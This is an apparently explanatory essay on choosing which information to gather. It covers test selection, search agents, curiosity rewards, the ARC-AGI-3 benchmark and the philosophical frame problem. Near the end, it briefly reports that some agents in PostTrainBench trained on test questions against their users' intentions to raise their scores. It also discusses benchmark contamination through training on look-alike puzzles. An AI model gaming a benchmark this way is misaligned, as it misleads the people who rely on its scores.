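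The value of a test also depends on earlier results. Suppose the doctor can repeat the 90% test and its errors are independent. After a positive result, repeating it is worthless, because even a negative would only bring the probability back to 30%, where the doctor would still treat. After a negative result, a repeat is worth up to 2.2, because a positive would change the doctor's decision. A fixed rule such as "always test twice" would waste the second test on the roughly one-third of patients whose first result is positive.

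### Choosing which tests to order

Most classifiers are designed for complete inputs. In active feature acquisition, the system starts with a few measurements and chooses which to buy next. Under the simplest rule, it computes V for each remaining measurement, subtracts the price, and buys the one with the largest difference. It stops when no difference is positive.

This rule looks only one step ahead, so it can stop too soon. The 60% test was worthless alone, so a doctor following the rule would never order it. But two independent tests of that kind, if both were negative, would lower the probability of disease to 16%, just under the threshold for treatment. Together they are worth 0.24, so a doctor should order both if the pair costs less than that. Looking further ahead solves the problem but takes much more computation, because the number of possible sequences of tests grows very quickly.

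The system also has to predict the result of a test it has not done, and hospital records are a biased source for learning to make these predictions. Doctors order scans mainly for patients who seem to need them, so the records contain few scans of patients who looked well. A system that ignores this may overestimate how often scans would find disease.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested this kind of choice on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system received a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate language model held the full case record and revealed only what the doctor or AI system asked for. The researchers added up the price of the visits and tests and checked the final diagnosis.

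OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and spent an average of $7,850 per case. In a second version, o3 played a panel of five doctors, including one who picked the tests that best separated the leading diagnoses and another who watched the cost. This version diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly and spent an average of $2,396, because it ordered fewer or cheaper tests. A version built for accuracy, with a larger budget of $7,184 per case, reached 85.5%.

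Practising doctors were right 19.9% of the time and spent $2,963, but the comparison is unfair to them. They had to work without colleagues or reference books, and the journal had published these cases because they were hard. Every patient also had a condition to diagnose, so the experiment doesn't show how much the system would spend on healthy people, who would account for most of the waste from unnecessary testing.

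### Choosing which question to ask

When the possible answers are known and there is no decision to make yet, information gain is a reasonable substitute for V. As in the halving example, the most informative yes-or-no question splits equally likely possibilities in half, so four questions can identify one condition out of 16.

A language model can supply both the questions and the likely answers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a method of this kind in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*:

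1. The model proposes several questions.
2. For each question, it sorts the remaining possibilities by the answer each would produce.
3. It repeats this for the questions that could follow, which gives a tree of possible conversations.
4. The program scores each branch by its information gain and passes the expected scores back up the tree.
5. The model asks the question with the best score, and the real answer removes some of the possibilities.

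This method raised the success rate by an average of 38.1% on medical diagnosis, technical troubleshooting and the game of twenty questions, compared with simply prompting the same models to ask questions. It also reduced the number of questions needed. However, it requires a good deal of extra computation before every question, which makes more sense when a patient's time is scarce than when the model could replace one good question with three quick ones.

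The method can find the true condition only if it is on the list of possibilities. Otherwise, the questions efficiently narrow down a list of wrong conditions, as in the halving search that never checked the films beyond 900. An even split can also be useless, for example if it only separates viral infections that are all treated with rest and fluids. Hospitals that know the treatments should weight the questions by V.

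### Whether to search, what to open and when to stop

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine and read the results. Under the earlier scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. An agent with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 points if it answers now. If a search would raise that chance to 95%, the expected score would rise to 0.8, so the search is worth up to 0.6 points. A further search that raises the chance to 97% is worth only 0.08. If we deduct 0.1 points for the time and money each search takes, the agent should search once and then answer.

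An AI system choosing which page to read gains little from a second copy of a press release, just as it gains little from duplicate training texts. A less relevant page from an independent source may be more useful.

These calculations require an accurate estimate of how likely the agent is to be right, and an overconfident agent will skip searches it needs. One alternative is to let the agent learn when to search by trial and error. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to write a query whenever they chose, read the passages that came back, and continue reasoning. Training rewarded only a correct final answer. The researchers excluded the retrieved passages from the training loss, so the models learned to use the passages rather than imitate them.

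On seven sets of factual questions, this training improved accuracy by 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion, compared with methods that gave the same models search results without the training. These gains are relative, so a 41% improvement would raise a score of 30 correct answers in 100 to about 42.

The reward in that experiment did not penalize searching, so the models learned what to look for better than they learned when to stop. A developer can subtract a small amount from the reward for each search. But if this penalty exceeds what a search usually adds early in training, when the model still writes poor queries, the model may learn never to search.

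### Exploring when the rules are unknown

Calculating V requires a list of possible results and their probabilities. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has neither. It may not know what its controls do or what would count as success, so researchers give it a substitute reward for exploring.

A novelty reward gives the agent more for reaching states it has rarely visited, for example 1/√N for a state it has visited N times. Counting fails when almost every state is slightly different, as with camera images, so researchers often use prediction error instead. The agent learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and gets a larger reward when the prediction is wrong. Once it can predict what happens in a corridor, it gets little reward for staying there and moves on to less predictable places.

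Both rewards fail when a television screen turns black or white at random. The best prediction is 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. A lever that opens a door might also give an error of 0.25 at first, but this falls to 0.04 and then 0.01 as the agent learns how the lever works. An agent that seeks prediction error will therefore leave the lever and stay with the television. Counting how often each pattern has appeared doesn't help if the screen has many pixels, because a random pattern of even 100 black and white squares will practically never repeat.

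In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a control that switched it to a random channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991): reward improvement in prediction. With this learning-progress reward, the agent receives 0.21 for the first fall in its error on the lever and 0.03 for the second. It receives nothing for the television, because the television's uncertainty is irreducible and so its predictions cannot improve.

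Progress is harder to measure than error because the agent has to compare its predictions before and after learning, and chance makes both noisy. An agent rewarded for progress may also abandon a task that takes long practice before any improvement shows. Like BALD, a learning-progress reward encourages the agent to learn anything learnable, even if it is irrelevant, such as facts about infants when the hospital treats only adults.

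Another approach keeps prediction error but changes what the agent predicts. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues had the agent predict the output of a fixed network with random parameters for the current screen. That output depends only on the screen, so the agent can learn it for familiar screens even if the next event is unpredictable. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very rare, the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. An endless supply of new images could still distract the agent.

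### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration directly. It follows the ARC Prize Foundation's two sets of grid puzzles and consists of 135 small games that the foundation's designers made by hand. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation has made 25 of the games public, uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps 55 for its contest.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. Each has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic mechanics. The designers wanted the games to require only basic ideas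 such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, though no one person had to finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

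The score measures how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human player completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level's score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The human number for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if there are two. An AI that takes twice that many actions scores 25% for the level, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6%. An AI scores zero for a level it doesn't finish, and the test stops it once it has used five times the human number.

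Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that finishes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many games an AI can solve.

When an agent is scored on how many actions it takes, an experiment is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more actions than it uses. Suppose an agent has a 15-action plan with a 60% chance of being right, and would need another 15 actions to carry out the alternative if the plan failed. Acting at once takes 21 actions on average. An experiment that showed which plan was right would cut that to 15, so it would be worthwhile if it took fewer than six actions. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, however long it takes, so the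 scoring favours agents that think through what they have already seen before trying something new.

The games also avoid the noisy-television problem, because their rules are deterministic and nothing changes until the player acts. This helps simple exploration methods. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, so a search with very little understanding can make some progress. That score isn't comparable with later scores on the full set.

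### Mistaking new games for old ones

Language models did very badly at first. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and the other three models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

To find out why, the foundation went through 160 recorded games by the next two models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models repeatedly mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The models assumed that a whole game worked like a familiar one because part of the screen looked similar, and they wasted actions testing moves that made sense only in the familiar game.

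In the most common failure, the models noticed what an action did but couldn't use that knowledge to make a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to copy the target picture.

Winning a level could also entrench a mistake. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The real rule involved matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be won with the wrong theory. As with the line and the parabola, the early evidence fitted both theories. They led to different predictions on the second level, and Opus 4.7 did not recover. A careful explorer might have used an action or two on the first level to check why it had won, although those actions would have counted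 against its score.

These explanations rest partly on the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation analysed the model in a separate mode that prompted it for fuller descriptions. Coding agents first analysed the recordings, and people then checked the findings by hand.

### What the model remembers between moves

In July, OpenAI argued that some of the confusion came from the test's harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, what tools it has and what it remembers between requests. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or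 about 42 screens at one character per cell.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes older material. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

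The foundation now reports two kinds of result. ARC Prize defines them in its testing policy:

- The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write.
- The provider adapter uses the model company's own tools for managing a long conversation. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that the testers can't read, and compacts older material.

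The next table combines the foundation's figures with those reported by Faisal for the standard harness in the autumn.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
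| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the 100% score under 17 November, and the foundation highlighted it when it announced its contest results on 4 December. The page also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That score presumably comes from an adapter, since the model's standard score was 81.2%.

The fair comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is an eightfold rise in under two months. Some reports used 99.9% for Astra, but the article notes that this score came from a different harness than Sol's.

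The adapter affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it was at least 98.4% at every level from medium up, and The Next Web reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

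Forgetting probably explains much of the gap, since an agent gains little from an experiment if it forgets what it learned. With the standard harness, the model has to decide after each move which observations to write down, before it knows which will matter. With the adapter, it can return to its earlier reasoning. The standard harness tests how well a model manages with little help, while the adapter is closer to what a customer would use.

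Neither harness contains hints about the games, unlike software that researchers design around particular games. The technical report describes one such harness from Duke University. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such results are little evidence of how well a system handles unfamiliar games, and keeps them off its official leaderboard.

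### How broad were the gains?

After the score rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, people disagreed about what Claude Opus 5 had learned. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the rise to strong logical reasoning and says the model finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten. In some of these games, the model wrote the rules as algebra, including equations for reflections.

But Opus 5 was also developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although Fable-class models had scored only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with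 common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the Witness results could not show what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The best reading of both tests seems to be that Opus 5 did improve, but more narrowly than its ARC-AGI-3 results alone would suggest.

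The foundation's technical report describes how a developer could generate millions of puzzles similar to a benchmark's, have a model solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The hidden puzzles would then be familiar to the model even if none had leaked. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. It cites as evidence that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

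ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. This makes training on copies of the public games less useful, but an agent could still benefit from training on a very wide range of invented games. That benefit isn't clearly a defect, because an agent that has practised exploring thousands of different games may have learned how to explore in general. Testing it on something other than a game would show whether it has.

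By September, the scores reflected few of the failures seen in the spring. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation found that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Systems built for the foundation's contest, which must run offline, also improved. The best, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

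The foundation called Astra's result a step change but declined to call it proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. An ARC-AGI-3 player doesn't know the goal at the start, but each game has one and shows when a level is complete. All the relevant evidence is on the screen or can be brought there with a few controls. A doctor with an unusual patient has far more things to measure, ask or look up, and no signal that the diagnosis is finished.

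## Can a system decide for itself what is relevant?

Before choosing a test, a doctor with an unusual patient has to work out which facts might matter. Critics of AI have long argued that a machine cannot do this and can only choose among inputs that people have already judged relevant, as an active learner chooses among the films a hospital has given it.

### The frame problem

The objection draws on the frame problem, which first arose in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a plan would achieve its goal. Such a program needs rules about what each action changes, and many more about what each action leaves unchanged. The frame problem is how to avoid needing all these extra rules.

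The entry *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. A red object starts in the house, and the program paints it blue and moves it to the garden. The program can then conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The designer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. But in a world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes five properties, the designer would have to add 99,500 such rules.

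A better solution is to assume by default that an action changes nothing else unless there is evidence that it does. Moving an object, for example, is assumed to leave its color unchanged, but that conclusion has to be dropped if the object is moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because in it a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore built logics in which new facts can cancel conclusions, and according to the encyclopedia the technical problem is more or less solved.

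In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same name for the wider problem of how an agent that knows a great deal finds the part it needs in time to act. He illustrated it with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

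The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant. The bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing the thousands of implications it has decided to ignore.

More knowledge would not have helped the robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find that figure among all the others. A good agent has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

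Telling a robot to consider only relevant facts doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the task. Suppose the robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant thing is the patch of shelf where the cup stood. A designer could write rules for recognising each situation, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. To recognise a situation, the robot has to pick out its relevant features, and to do that it has to recognise some wider situation.

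### Small and large worlds

The objection rests on two premises:

1. An algorithm works within a representation that someone fixed beforehand, meaning a set of variables and the operations allowed on them.
2. In an open world, no fixed representation contains everything that may turn out to matter.

If both are true, finding what is relevant cannot be wholly algorithmic.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest recent defence of this argument. It borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because its rules define every position and legal move. In a large world, nobody can list the possibilities in advance, and most clues are scarce or ambiguous. For example, a doctor may discover that a patient caught pneumonia from a pet parrot, a possibility that no hospital form lists.

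Relevance realization is their term for turning an ill-defined problem in a large world into a well-defined one. They argue that every living thing does this, including bacteria. Algorithms, they argue, never face the problem because they exist in a small world, where "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time."

They argue for the second premise on the grounds that the features that might matter have no definite limit and share no common property that a program could look for. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because a rule such as "ask about recent travel" is useful only after the doctor has recognised the kind of case it fits, which already takes a sense of what is relevant. A program could search for the best representation, but that search needs limits, and setting them is the same sort of problem.

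Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can imitate parts of relevance realization but deny that it can capture the whole. They compare this limit to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. The comparison is only an analogy, since Gödel's theorem concerns formal proof and has no direct bearing on whether a program can decide what is relevant.

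### How fixed is a program's representation?

The first premise is true of Dennett's robots, whose designers chose every term the robots could think in. It is true of a modern language model only in a weaker sense. Developers fix the format of the input, but training shapes the concepts the model uses, and the format excludes very little. Text can describe a parrot even if the developers never thought about parrots. An agent with tools can also add a variable to its problem by asking about pets or ordering a test for the infection.

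Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, built a program, R3CON, that revises its view of what is relevant as it reads. It answers questions about collections of documents that are too large for a language model to take in at once:

1. The model reads each document and summarises what it contributes to the question.
2. It reads each document again, now alongside the summaries of all the others, and writes a new summary from scratch.
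3. It proposes a structure that suits the question, such as a table or a graph.
4. It fills in this structure from the original documents, and a coding agent uses the result to answer the question.

One example question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper in Bram Stoker's novel reports an unidentified corpse lashed to a ship's helm. In a separate document, the ship's log, the captain writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel. On its second reading, R3CON connected the two documents and identified the corpse as the captain. It found all 13 victims, while none of nine other methods correctly accounted for the deaths on the ship.

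On CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions each draw on hundreds of documents, R3CON answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the best of the nine. Without the first two steps, its score fell to 52.6%. But a built-in procedure may not be essential, since Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 70% without one. It used a much stronger model, however, and cost 3.7 times as much.

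R3CON is based on an earlier theory of relevance realization by John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the program only imitates the real process, and that its world is small because a user supplied both the question and the documents. The point about the small world is fair. Whether the program only imitates the process depends on what "fixed" means. If a fixed representation is a fixed list of concepts, the first premise is false of systems that learn new concepts. If only the format is fixed, such as text, the premise is true, but a program could still identify something its developers never considered.

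The old objection is partly right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, because each one stops being a fridgeon. Assuming that most things stay the same therefore works only with the right concepts, and data alone cannot determine which concepts are right, as with Le Lan and Dinh's change of scale. A language model learns much of what counts as relevant from text by people, who mostly wrote down what they thought worth mentioning. Its judgement of relevance is therefore partly inherited from theirs, though medical students also inherit part of their judgement from other people.

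### Is a good guess enough?

People are finite too, so the second premise also applies to them. Dennett points out that even very intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans, for example when they try to move a piano upstairs. They get by with remembered advice and frequent checks. People would therefore also fail a standard that required a complete solution to the problem of relevance.

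Fodor answered that human limits don't explain how anyone decides what to consider and what to ignore. It is reasonable to expect a theory of the mind to explain this, and nobody seems to have produced one that does. *What active inference still can't do* notes that no comprehensive explanation is generally accepted, and disputes a recent claim that active inference, a theory of perception and action based on prediction, provides one.

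A developer can make progress without such a theory, because a system can learn in training what is relevant. The search agents trained with Search-R1 learned what to look for from a reward for correct answers, without a definition of relevance. Dreyfus's regress can also stop at a habit that the system never chose. The system acts on the habit and revises it when the result is unexpected. This works only if mistakes show up in time. R1's mistake showed up too late, and the mistake in the halving search that never labelled a film beyond 900 would not have shown up at all.

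Tests of language models on the frame problem are less informative than they look. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to guide a visitor to a library. The prompt listed ten facts about the city, including a building that might collapse and a park with mimosa in bloom. The models had to say which facts affected the route, then adjust the route when a path closed. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 53.6 points out of 60, while four small open models scored below 6. But Oka had already listed the candidate facts, and even if the old objection is right, a machine can choose from such a list. A language model also graded the answers.

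*ProRAC* (2025) found that language models' errors in reasoning about actions resembled the classical problems. Models sometimes failed to update an object's state after an action, or missed an indirect effect, as R1 did. Learned systems can still make such errors, but that doesn't mean they always will. In spring 2026, leading models mistook the new games of ARC-AGI-3 for Tetris or Pong, but by the autumn the best models finished nearly all of the games.

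Those games are still a small world with fixed rules, but critics who make this point should say in advance which tasks belong to the large world. Otherwise they can call any task small once a program masters it, and no result could count against their argument. A fairer test would give an agent a real problem and access to many sources, with the decisive fact hidden somewhere that neither the prompt nor the usual procedure points to.

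### What would living things add?

Living things, like programs, have limited senses and time. Jaeger and colleagues argue that living things differ because they make and repair themselves. A cell's enzymes, for example, drive the reactions that replace those enzymes. If this process stops, the cell dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. That gives it a goal of its own, which makes some features of its surroundings relevant. A program cannot die in this way, so they argue that it has no reason of its own to act.

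Their simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from toxins. They describe this response as an inherited habit, shaped by trial and error over many generations, and add that a bacterium cannot learn a new model of the world during its life. This makes the first premise look less important, because if a bacterium can realize relevance with a few inherited responses, a fixed representation does not prevent a system from doing so. A language model can take account of far more kinds of fact than a bacterium can. But unlike the bacterium, it has no stake in the outcome, so the argument now depends on purpose.

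Jaeger and colleagues also draw on the biologist Robert Rosen to argue that no algorithm can fully capture self-manufacture. Rosen called an organism "closed to efficient causation" because it produces its own catalysts. He also claimed that no computer can simulate an organism. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) report that the first idea is uncontroversial but the second has caused much argument.

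*A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) expresses this kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language for computation, and concludes that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it. *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023) objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Enactivists, who see cognition as arising from an organism's interactions with its environment, cannot accept either assumption.

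Other enactivists embrace computation. *Closing the Loop* (2024) proposes a computational form of enactivism in which living things and their surroundings are not logically independent. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) builds relevance realization into a computational theory.

Jaeger and colleagues partly answer the simulation argument. They say closure is only part of what makes something alive, because the forms of an organism's parts keep changing in ways nobody can list beforehand. They also distinguish simulating a process from carrying it out. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about how an ant walks. An observer could describe the gait as an elaborate computation, even though the shape of the ant's body and its contact with the ground produce much of the movement.

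That distinction matters a lot for the nature of life, but much less for choosing data. A simulated stomach doesn't digest food, but a program that simulates a radiologist's choice of film does choose a film, and whether it chose well depends on what the film was for.

### Who sets the purpose?

A system can have three kinds of control over its goals. It can choose how to pursue a goal that someone else has given it, make a vague goal more precise, or have goals of its own. The systems in the table do the first, and some also do the second.

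| System | What people fixed | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Active learner using EPIG | The pool, the formula and the target films | Which film to label next |
| AutoData's agents | The pool and the score | The selection rule |
| R3CON | The question and the documents | Which facts matter and how to organise them |
| DataMaster | The pool and a request in words | What counts as a good example |
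| Player of ARC-AGI-3 | A game with a definite goal | What the goal is |
| Absolute Zero | The types of problem and the reward formula | Which coding problems to set itself |

DataMaster comes closest to deciding what a purpose means, because it writes its own scoring criteria for the request. An ARC-AGI-3 player only has to discover a goal that the designers have already set. Absolute Zero sets its own problems, but only to earn a reward that its developers defined.

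Making a goal more precise can change which data is relevant. In the earlier example of a disease test, needless treatment cost 20 and a missed case cost 100, so the doctor treated any patient with a risk above 17%. Suppose an agent has to set these costs itself and puts a missed case at 60, leaving needless treatment at 20. The threshold rises to 25%, and a patient with a 20% risk is no longer treated. The agent will also look for different data, because the most useful test is now one that separates patients with a risk above 25% from those below it.

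No amount of medical data can show that 100 is right and 60 is wrong, because the number represents how much the hospital cares about each kind of harm. An agent can estimate the number from past decisions or ask for it. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* describes a similar difference in tests of search engines, where a program and a human assessor both predict which documents are relevant, but the assessor often wrote the request and so knows its purpose. An agent that fills in such numbers itself should at least report them, so that a doctor can correct them before the agent collects any data.

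None of the systems in the table needed a goal of its own. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on test questions, against their users' intentions, but they did so to raise the score those users had given them as a goal. Their behavior therefore isn't evidence that they had goals of their own, and it shows that a system can act against its users' intentions without choosing its own goal.

It is harder to say what would count as a system having a goal of its own. Developers could make a program earn its computing time and delete it if it failed, which would give it something like a need to survive. Jaeger and colleagues would call this an imposed motive, because the program would not be making and maintaining itself. But people also got many of their motives from evolution, and they often care about things that have little to do with staying alive. For example, a radiologist can tell which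 shadow on a film matters even though the radiologist's survival doesn't depend on it.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that a system containing organisms, such as an economy, can have the kind of organisation they think a program lacks. By that standard, a hospital and its software together would have this organisation even if the software alone did not. The staff can provide the concern for patients while the program looks for relevant facts, including ones the staff had not thought to ask about.
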